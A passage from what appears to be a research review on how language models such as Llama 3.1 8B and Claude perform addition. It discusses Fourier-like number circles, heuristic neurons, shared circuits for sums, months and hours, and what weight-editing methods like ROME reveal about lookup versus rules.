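Lindsey and colleagues say their examples are successes selected from a larger number of attempts. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

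### A bag of heuristics or a sum of waves

Nikankin and colleagues reject memorization as an explanation because a few neurons, each responding to a pattern that many problems share, explain most of the model's accuracy. They also argue against a single algorithm because the patterns vary, an "unordered combination" of them is enough, and the model makes mistakes that a robust algorithm would not. They accept that models also use Fourier features, but consider that account a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

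The case against memorization seems much stronger than the case against an algorithm. Neurons that add on circles can also look like separate heuristics, as they do in the small networks, and the matching procedure could not distinguish the two. Suppose a neuron's activation is a pure wave of period 10 in the answer, peaking at answers ending in 8. The neuron is most active on exactly those answers, so it matches that digit pattern perfectly. A neuron whose wave has a very long period and a peak at 165 is most active on answers around 165, so it matches the range from 150 to 180 perfectly. In both cases, the procedure doesn't measure the graded response to other answers, which for the wave of period 10 is still 81% of the peak at answers ending in 7 or 9.

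Kantamneni and Tegmark, who model number representations as a helix, fit neurons in GPT-J with sums of waves. Feucht and colleagues have since sorted 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by period and found that neurons with the same period together indicate the correct residue. This is the most direct evidence against the description "unordered", because it shows that neurons that look unrelated individually are organised as a group.

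Mistakes don't rule out an algorithm either, since the pizza networks follow a rule and still make them.

Decimal circles don't explain some neurons well. One in layer 29 of Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose answer is a multiple of 8. The numbers it promotes most include 192, 384, 576 and 768, which are common in computing, so it may respond to a memorized group of familiar numbers. In Claude, Anthropic's researchers found features for sums that begin with certain digits, and waves don't describe these well. The neuron for equal numbers is a less convincing special case. Subtracting two numbers gives 0 exactly when they are equal, so the neuron could just as well be detecting that answer.

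In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct more systematically. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the top candidates on all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. To find neurons whose contribution depended on the remainder of the sum, they scored each neuron by the chance that it contributes more to a random sum with a given remainder than to a random sum without it. A score of 0.5 means the neuron carries no information about the remainder, and 0 or 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

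For every last digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or higher, or 0.1 or lower. The team found one strong neuron for division by 2 and one for division by 5. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. We would expect these results from circles of period 2, 5 and 10, though a table of decimal digits would also explain most of them.

The result is hard to reconcile with Nikankin and colleagues' list of residue heuristics, which includes remainders after division by 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13. They dropped divisors that no neuron matched, so they must have found some neurons that matched these. The difference may arise because their search also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, and included remainders of the input numbers as well as of the answer. Or their matches for these divisors may have barely passed the 60% threshold.

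Arora and colleagues' figures also allow a rough test of whether single neurons follow single waves. Their best neuron for sums ending in 1, in layer 21, accounted for 2.40% of the measured output on those sums and an average of 0.04% on all others. If its activation and its effect on the answers both followed one wave of period 10, its contribution to sums ending in 0 or 2 would be about 65% of its peak. Those sums alone would raise the average for sums not ending in 1 to about 0.35%. The neuron is therefore much more sharply tuned than a single wave.

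Sharp tuning to one digit is not evidence against computation on circles, because a model must eventually turn positions on circles into a choice of token. Adding waves of period 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 in the right proportions gives a peak at one last digit and the same low value at the other nine. A neuron in a late layer that reads several circles could therefore respond to a single last digit. Tuning alone can't distinguish such a neuron from one on the output side of a digit table.

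"Bag of heuristics" is thus a fair description of how the neurons look individually, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are independent rules. To show that, the team would have to find that the neurons' peaks and strengths follow no common plan. Whether the neurons act independently may also depend on the tokenizer. All four models in the study can put several digits in one token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. In the training runs of Fu and colleagues, the tokenizer also determined whether decimal circles reliably emerged.

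### Neurons or learned features

The findings so far depend on what researchers count as one unit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, summarise the case against using neurons as the unit. Interpretable features typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing a circuit through neurons therefore produces one that is too large to understand or that mixes separate functions.

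Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because many measured a feedforward layer's output, after the writing vectors were added together, instead of the neurons' activations. On a grammar test in which Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are", circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders closed when the team also used a better method for estimating each unit's contribution. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

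Anthropic's researchers found that their transcoder features were clearly better than neurons on every measure they used. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic tested only neurons whose weaker activations had been set to zero, and did not apply the same tracing method to unmodified neurons. Arora and colleagues' own results suggest that neurons are good enough for studying addition, since they found the same types of unit in Llama that Anthropic found in Claude, including units for last digits and, less cleanly, for tens digits.

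They also point out that circuits of neurons are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that automatic labels are not yet much help. A neuron in layer 28 that contributes almost only to sums ending in 7 has a machine-written label about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. Another, for sums with 6 as the tens digit, has a label that mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. The labels may be incomplete rather than wrong, because the neurons may also help to predict dates, but someone who searched the labels for arithmetic would miss both neurons.

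Ye and colleagues found neurons and learned features about equally easy to interpret. They also checked whether the two correspond. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared the writing vectors of 9,216 neurons with those of 16,384 transcoder features. Only 527 features, or 3.2%, had a close counterpart among the neurons, and 66% had nothing similar. The transcoder may have split the neurons' mixed roles into simpler parts, or it may have introduced features that the model doesn't have. Ye and colleagues say their analysis can't fully distinguish these possibilities.

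Interpretability scores are also inconclusive. One such score measures how well a language model can summarise when a unit fires and use that summary to predict the unit's activity on new text. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and sparse autoencoder features 0.78, but neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68.

The choice of unit can even decide whether a mechanism looks like a table. Each transcoder feature has one reading vector. If the inputs still encode the two numbers separately, the feature's response before the nonlinear step is a sum of two parts, p(a) + q(b). For any such sum,

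response(1, 4) + response(2, 3) = response(1, 3) + response(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and fires when the total is positive. No single feature like this can detect that a sum is 5. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. Detecting the sum takes an intermediate step, which features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" can provide. Anthropic's researchers explain the table-like features in Claude this way and say that the constraint also applies to the model's own neurons.

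The gated neurons in Llama 3 don't have this constraint. If the gate computes a + b − 4.5 and the up vector computes 5.5 − a − b, the neuron's activation is positive for whole numbers only when the sum is 5. A transcoder trained to imitate a layer of such neurons would still use features with one reading vector each, so it could contain table entries where the layer compares a sum with a threshold. Table-like features are therefore better evidence for lookup when the model's own neurons show the same pattern, or when an intervention gives a result that only a table would produce. The change from 1995 to 1998 shows that Claude depends on the last-digit path, but a rule that added last digits on a circle would also have given 1998.

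## Evidence from reuse across tasks and notations

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same "6 plus 9" feature for plain sums and for dating a journal volume. If a model learned sums, months and clock times as separate tables, training would not favour storing them in the same neurons, because an entry for "six months after August" doesn't help with 6 + 8. A rule for addition would help with both, so reuse across tasks is a stronger test of whether a model has learned one than accuracy on any single task. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* argues that training favours using the same parameters for related tasks because a network has a limited number of them.

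### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with intervals of up to two years, and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Llama's representations of the months form a circle, so it could answer by moving six places around that circle. Four months after November would then be no harder to find than four months after January.

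The model was much less accurate when the answer fell past the end of the year. With January counted as 1, it answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those with larger sums. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61% for hours and from 95% to 65% for weekdays. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, and only later converts 14 to February. A table with weak entries for long intervals could produce the same drop in accuracy, so supporting this conclusion requires evidence from inside the model.

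### Locating the sum

The team used a method called distributed alignment search. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few directions in the residual stream along which swapping activations between prompts changes the answer in a predicted way:

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Here h₁ is the vector on the original prompt, h₂ is the vector on another prompt, and the columns of R are the learned directions. For example, if the original prompt is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October", replacing the original's starting month with the other's should produce December, which is two months after October.

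The team trained these directions separately for each task, using 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums. The table shows how often swaps at the last token, just before and just after the feedforward layer in layer 18, gave the predicted answer on test pairs.

| Task | Starting value, before | Number to add, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
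| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often after this layer, so the layer seems to combine the two inputs into an answer. Probes could not reliably detect the answer's circle of months or weekdays at this position until layers 22 to 25, so this step does not seem to depend on that circle.

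Distributed alignment search trains directions to change the answer, and Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that this kind of method can exaggerate a direction's role. Patching between tasks is a stricter test because the team did not train the directions for it.

### Patching between sums and months

If the model represents 14 in the same way after "6+8=" and after "six months after August", patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. The model answered with a month rather than 14, so later layers must have converted the sum into a month.

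Patches in the other direction, from month prompts into addition prompts, are more revealing. Patching from "six months after August" made the model answer 14. Over 60% of patches from months gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month. The patches also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A table that mapped the question directly to the month would not be expected to preserve that difference.

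The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. Many of its errors therefore seem to arise when it converts the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues plausibly suggest that the extra 100 appears because the model never needs to represent hundreds in these tasks, where the sums are small. The periods they found are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle. A code with one part for the tens digit and another for the units would not distinguish them either.

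The results for weekdays are less consistent. Patching weekdays into addition gave numbers that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best when Feucht and colleagues counted Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation. The two numberings may still be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, which lies at the same point as 0 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 that the team steered.

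### Steering with probes trained on sums

Successful patches show that the tasks share a code, but not that the code is circular. The team therefore trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of 2π(a+b)/T for every period T up to 150. When they applied the probes to the cyclic tasks, they found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, even though these tasks have natural periods of 7, 12 and 24.

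They then used the probes' directions to change the sum. To steer towards a new sum n′, they moved the point on each circle to

(αr cos(2πn′/T), αr sin(2πn′/T))

where r is the point's original distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, which lies at 252° on the circle of period 10. Moving the point to 216°, the position of 6, and adjusting the other circles to match should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, steering moved probability towards the intended answers in all four tasks.

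Since the probes were not trained on questions about months, the steering result is good evidence that the cyclic tasks use the code for sums. But the team had to set α to 10, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. Steering also worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the circles in layer 18 may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

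### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, the team measured how much of each neuron's writing vector d lies within the directions that carry the answer:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A random vector would score about 0.06 with 16 directions. The team set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which 28 neurons passed for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the cyclic tasks were among the 28 for sums. The neurons overlap partly because the tasks' directions overlap, so ablation is a more independent test. The table gives the model's accuracy, with intervals of at most one cycle for the cyclic tasks.

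| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others in the layer set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

These 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, therefore account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. They do not perform the addition alone, since the other 31 layers stayed intact throughout. When the team kept only the 28, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Accuracy on the cyclic tasks stayed well above chance without the 28, so other parts of the model can produce some of the answers.

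The neurons also mattered for new wordings. On one rephrased question about weekdays, setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39% to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons in the layer, so the model needed other neurons as well.

### How the neurons add

Each of the 28 neurons has an activation that repeats with one of the six periods, and it writes to the circle with the same period. On the cyclic tasks, most of the neurons read one input mainly through the gate and the other mainly through the up vector, while the rest read both inputs through both the gate and the up vector. One neuron in this second group has period 10 and responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00.

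An idealised pair of neurons shows how multiplying the two readings can isolate the sum. Let α and β now be the angles of the two inputs on one circle, and let p and q be the angles to which a neuron's gate and up vector respond most. The product of the readings is

cos(α−p) cos(β−q) = ½ cos(α+β−p−q) + ½ cos(α−β−p+q)

The first term depends on the sum of the angles, which the model needs, while the second depends on their difference and would cause errors. A neuron with p and q both shifted by 90° has the same second term, but its first term has the opposite sign, so subtracting its product leaves only cos(α+β−p−q).

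Real neurons are less exact, partly because the gate suppresses most negative readings, but they work in groups. Each neuron's writing vector can be drawn as an arrow on its circle. The activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses its direction. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so its position on the period-5 circle is 144°. The arrows of the six period-5 neurons point in various directions, but the combined arrow points roughly to 144°. If the starting hour increases while the interval stays the same, the combined arrow rotates around the circle.

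This is close to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, where the circles for two inputs become a circle for their sum. The explanation fits the cyclic tasks better than plain sums, where all 28 neurons read a mixture of both numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the inputs may be partly combined before they reach the layer, which would also explain why swapping separate inputs worked only about 60% of the time on sums.

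Two neurons have period 2 and track whether the sum is odd or even. One fires for an even number plus an odd one, the other fires only for two even numbers, and they write in opposite directions. When the team switched off just these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 and 15. This kind of error is expected if the model handles parity separately, but there is no reason to expect it if the model looks up whole questions in a table.

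### A shared rule or a shared table

These results make it very unlikely that Llama stores separate tables for sums, months, weekdays and hours, but all four tasks could still share a small table of digit pairs. The neuron that fires only when both numbers are even looks like one entry in a four-entry parity table, and with period 2 such a table differs little from a rule.

For longer periods, the small number of neurons suggests that the model uses a rule rather than a lookup table. A table with one neuron for each pair of remainders would need 25 neurons for period 5 and 100 for period 10, but the team found six for period 5 and 28 in total. This is not conclusive, because networks can store more entries than they have neurons.

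Other steps seem more like lookup. Feucht and colleagues' formal description includes one lookup table that turns August into 8 and another that turns 2 into February. They did not study how the model gets from 14 to February. It probably doesn't apply a general rule for remainders, since it does poorly on explicit questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?". Its accuracy on months was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% in the next cycle and 31% in the one after that. A table learned from text, in which long intervals are presumably rare, could produce this decline.

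### Sharper circles and other models

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the months task to sums of up to 96. Llama's overall accuracy was 36.3%. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on questions with sums up to 24. This raised accuracy on the full set to 71.9% and made the circles with base-10 periods more regular. They trained another adapter only to move the two inputs closer to their ideal positions on the circles in layer 18. With this adapter, Llama's accuracy was 73.3%, although the team never trained it on the answers.

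This is evidence that the circles matter, but they can't explain all of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training must therefore have changed something useful outside the circles. That change might have helped the model convert sums to months, a step where many of its errors seem to arise, but the experiment doesn't show this.

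Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, so it is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to other models. Their sums went no higher than 36 for months and 200 for plain addition, and their questions only counted forwards. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied the same search method to Google's multimodal model Gemma 4 12B. They found 22 directions that control the answer, but the 11 most closely aligned with circles recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. They examined Gemma near the end of the network, in layer 43 of 48, so circles may play a larger role in earlier layers.

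Gemma uses much of the same number code for addition and subtraction. When Juan and colleagues used directions trained on one operation for the other, the directions recovered an average of 77% of the effect.

Attention heads can also serve several tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that track how many words remain when the model has to write a sentence of a given length. Probes built from these heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

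### Symbols, words and code

Another way to test for reuse is to keep the calculation the same and change the notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In Llama 3 8B, they used only problems that the model answered correctly and searched the second half of the network for the most important neurons in each notation. They then kept the neurons shared by all three notations.

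They then looked for problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, but copying from code was less reliable and worked less well when more neurons were copied. Copying random neurons had almost no effect.

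Naganna and colleagues conclude that these failures mostly reflect different activity in a shared circuit rather than separate circuits. But the model may already have computed the answer by this point in the successful run, in which case the copied activations would only carry it over. The model also writes the same number token in all three notations, so we would expect the neurons that promote that token to overlap even if the calculations were separate. On symbolic problems, nearly four-fifths of the heuristic labels the team gave the shared addition neurons concern the result, not the two numbers being added.

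The team also used Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure to label each shared neuron separately in each notation. The table shows how often the labels agreed in Llama 3 8B. The overlap in the last column is the number of labels that two notations share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Operation | Same labels in all three notations | Expected by chance | Average overlap between two notations |
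|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three notations, but most kept part of their role. The overlap was lowest for division, though Naganna and colleagues advise caution about that result because division problems have fewer distinct answers. Of the shared division neurons, 55% received any label, compared with 76% for addition.

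*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared sums written in digits with sums written in English, Spanish and Italian words, using 13 models. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. The study also identified the most important 1% of feedforward neurons for each format and compared each language's set with the digit set. Of the neurons in either set, 14.5% were in both for English, 7.8% for Spanish and 6.9% for Italian, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance.

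This small overlap doesn't necessarily conflict with Naganna and colleagues' results. De Varda's team included problems that the models got wrong, and the models presumably had to write their answers as words, which would require different output neurons. Models with more overlap also did better in English, and when a problem in words barely engaged the neurons for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. We would expect this if the models have one addition mechanism that number words often fail to activate. But de Varda and colleagues caution that knowing which neurons two formats share doesn't reveal what algorithm those neurons carry out.

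### Similar work in different parts

Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are independent. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) suggests that a few shared connections may be important in several tasks, in which case counting connections would understate how much the tasks have in common.

Different components may also do similar work. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models that process both text and images, using five tasks, including adding two numbers. On average, the text and image versions of a task shared only 18% of their components. Yet performance hardly changed when they swapped the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the two versions.

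Juan and colleagues found a possible reason in Gemma. Directions learned from text or images recovered only 53% of the effect of the same operation in the other format, but a rotation and rescaling raised this to 91%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, but along different directions. A feedforward neuron's input directions are fixed, so a model might need different neurons to apply the same rule to each format.

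In other cases, a skill does not carry over at all. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no overlap in 74% of cases between the attention heads that mattered for counting in images and those that mattered for counting in text. Accuracy on text stayed above 50%, but accuracy on images fell sharply beyond five objects and was close to zero by 15. The study attributes this gap to the lack of a shared counting circuit, which prevents the models from applying what they have learned about counting in text to images.

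## What editing experiments show

A small table of digit pairs could still explain why Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Editing the weights could help test this, because changing the part of the model that produces one answer should affect every other answer that depends on that part.

### What an edit to one sum would change

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer to 27 + 48. The table shows how widely the edit should disrupt the model's other answers if it alters the mechanism that produced the original answer.

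| What produces the answer | Edit | Effect on other sums |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for each pair | Replace 75 with 76 in the entry for 27 and 48 | None |
| A table of last digits | Make the entry for 7 and 8 give 6 | 37 + 18 becomes 56, as do the last digits of the other sums of this form |
| Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 | Turn each circle by one step | Every sum gets a last digit that is one too high, so 21 + 13 becomes 35 |
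| A rough estimate of size | Raise estimates near 75 by ten | Sums of similar size come out ten too high, so 31 + 44 becomes 85 |

Any of the last three patterns would be strong evidence that the model does not store a separate entry for each pair. An edit with no side effects would be weaker evidence that it does, because the edit might only have added an exception to a rule.

No published experiment appears to change one sum in a language model's weights and then check sums with the same residue or a similar size. *DUnE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It is a benchmark with 184 arithmetic edits, such as "54 \* 76 = 4104", and it tests them with 1,065 word problems, such as the cost of 76 dozen T-shirts at $54 a dozen. After fine-tuning on all the benchmark's edits at once, Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 43.0% of the problems, the same as before, and Flan-T5-XXL improved only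 from 8.6% to 11.6%. With the right equation in the prompt instead, the models solved 82.3% and 95.5%, respectively.

These equations are all true, so learning them would not conflict with a rule for arithmetic. The team trained the model on them together, so they could not have traced a side effect to any one equation. Akyürek and colleagues say that an edit to 13 + 62 should not change, for example, the model's answer to roughly how many apples there are in 100 lbs. A test of the two accounts would instead check whether the edit changes the model's answer to 23 + 52.

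### Athletes and their sports

Most editing research concerns facts that follow no rule. Knowing one basketball player's team doesn't help anyone work out another's, so the model has to look these facts up. The experiments therefore show how lookup in feedforward layers works when the model has little alternative.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they reduced the process to feedforward layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons. This smaller network gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

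The layers have to combine the first and last names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but we can't infer from this that someone called Michael Duncan does. A neuron that only adds a contribution from each name can't activate for both players while staying inactive for both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, just as a single transcoder feature can't detect a sum of 5.

Experiments contradicted the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons each detect particular full names and output all the model's stored facts about those people. If that were true, the layers would work independently, and the same neurons would matter for every fact about a person. But performance dropped significantly when the team cut the connections between layers, and for nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact had almost no relation to its importance for another. The only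 exception was a pair of years, 1984 for his NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics.

The Google DeepMind team also considered a two-stage process, in which early layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other and later layers look up that code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe should not be able to read the athlete's sport from those layers, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step at layer 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for invented combinations of names, so they must already depend on what the model has learned. But they also removed much of the additive structure of the names, so the team considers a partial version of this hypothesis possible but very hard to falsify.

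One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it partly amplifies information from earlier layers, and it also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The researchers concluded that they had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup.

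In a later part of the series, Google DeepMind argues that this failure may be unavoidable. Over a finite set of inputs, anyone can describe a neuron as a lookup table, such as one that gives 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network as a sum of these tables. This is also true of a network that follows a rule, but a rule allows a shorter description in terms of properties that many inputs share and that help with new inputs. A pure memorization task has no such properties, so the table is the only description available.

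The heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B respond to properties of sums, including their last digits and approximate size. A model that had only memorized whole sums would not need such neurons, though one with a table of digits would.

The athlete study also makes the first row of the table above look less realistic. Even where the model has to look things up, the team could not tie the lookup to particular neurons or a single layer. Changing one entry would probably require changing weights that other entries also depend on.

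### How ROME changes a fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published two methods for changing facts in feedforward layers, ROME and MEMIT. ROME changes one fact in one layer, while MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. Both treat a feedforward layer as a memory of key-value pairs, where a key is the whole list of neuron activations on a prompt rather than the reading vector of one neuron.

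Let k be this list at the last token of the subject, such as "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", and let W be the matrix of writing vectors, so that the layer's output is Wk. The method first searches for an output m that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k produces m. The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = (m − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

ROME adjusts this formula using statistics on how activations vary in a larger body of text, which helps to protect other facts. Without the adjustment, the layer's output on another prompt, with activations k′, changes by

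(m − Wk) (k·k′) / (k·k)

The spillover therefore depends on how similar the two lists of activations are. For sums, the formula gives the predictions in the table above. If every pair has its own neuron, 27 + 48 and 37 + 18 activate different neurons, so k·k′ is zero and the edit doesn't affect 37 + 18. If the neurons repeat with period 10, the two sums activate many of the same neurons. When k·k′ is 60% of k·k, the output on 37 + 18 shifts 60% as far as the output on 27 + 48.

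Researchers could calculate this part of the spillover from the activations alone. An edit would also show whether later layers turn the shift into a different answer. Prompts that end in "=" probably share some activity that has nothing to do with the numbers, so the comparison should include unrelated sums such as 12 + 60.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens so the model could no longer answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. With the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" is 92.3% normally and 0.1% with noise. The layers that raise this probability most when restored seem to carry the fact.

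Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in those layers. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and tried to replace each with a false one. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieves:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% in layer 6, the default, and above 96% in every other layer the team tested except the last. Causal tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13 in layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

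Scores so close to 100% leave little variation within a layer for any measure of location to explain. But the finding also held when the team scored the edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris, and when they used other methods of editing and localization. Even in a variant of editing that closely imitates causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

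Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override information from other layers. If the same is true of arithmetic, changing layer 18 to make Llama answer 76 would not prove that layer 18 normally computes the sum.

The location may still affect how thoroughly an edit replaces the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied the athletes again in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used probes to find the feedforward layers where an athlete's sport becomes readable, then fine-tuned only those layers to assign new sports to 16 or 64 athletes. These edits held up better than edits guided by causal tracing, both when the question was multiple choice and when the team retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned. Edits guided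 by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. An edit almost anywhere can change the model's answer to a familiar prompt, but edits in the layers that look up the fact seem less likely to leave the model another way to produce the old answer.

### What recent tests of editing found

More recent work suggests that many edits do not change a fact in the ordinary sense. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One edit was meant to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also did so when the prompt ended in "is not". When the team made the edit with the negated sentence,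 the models still answered "English" to both prompts.

Liu and colleagues infer that the methods create a shortcut from the name to the new answer that largely bypasses the words between them. The methods also did significantly worse on questions about whether the new statement was true or false. Someone who changed a model's answer to 27 + 48 from 75 to 76 would therefore need to check "48 + 27", "27 × 48" and a word problem, because the edit might only link the tokens 27 and 48 to 76, which would show little about how the model adds.

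Existing methods also tend to change neighbouring facts. According to *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), this happens because the search for the new output m uses only the new fact. The paper proposes including a neighbouring fact in that search. This should reduce unwanted changes, but it would also hide the side effects that matter most for testing the two accounts.

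Some damage from editing doesn't show up in the usual tests. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how a model chooses between what it has learned and what a retrieved document says. After a thousand edits, the model chose much worse on facts that nobody had edited, although its accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning was unchanged. The average score for these choices hid the problem because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Errors in sums could cancel in the same way if some answers were ten too high and others ten too low, so a test should check each sum as well as the average error.

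Researchers have also built layers that hold facts of their choice without retraining, as Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. They add that it is still unclear how trained models store facts.

### Moving a birth year

A model has to memorize Karl Popper's birth year, 1902, because no rule gives it, but the model could still represent the recalled year as a position on a number line. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such a line and tried to move the represented values along it.

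For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, researchers asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and used partial least squares to find directions that vary with the model's answers. Seven directions out of 5,120 predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The method found nothing useful when they shuffled the answers.

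They then shifted the activations along one direction at a time:

h′ = h + αu

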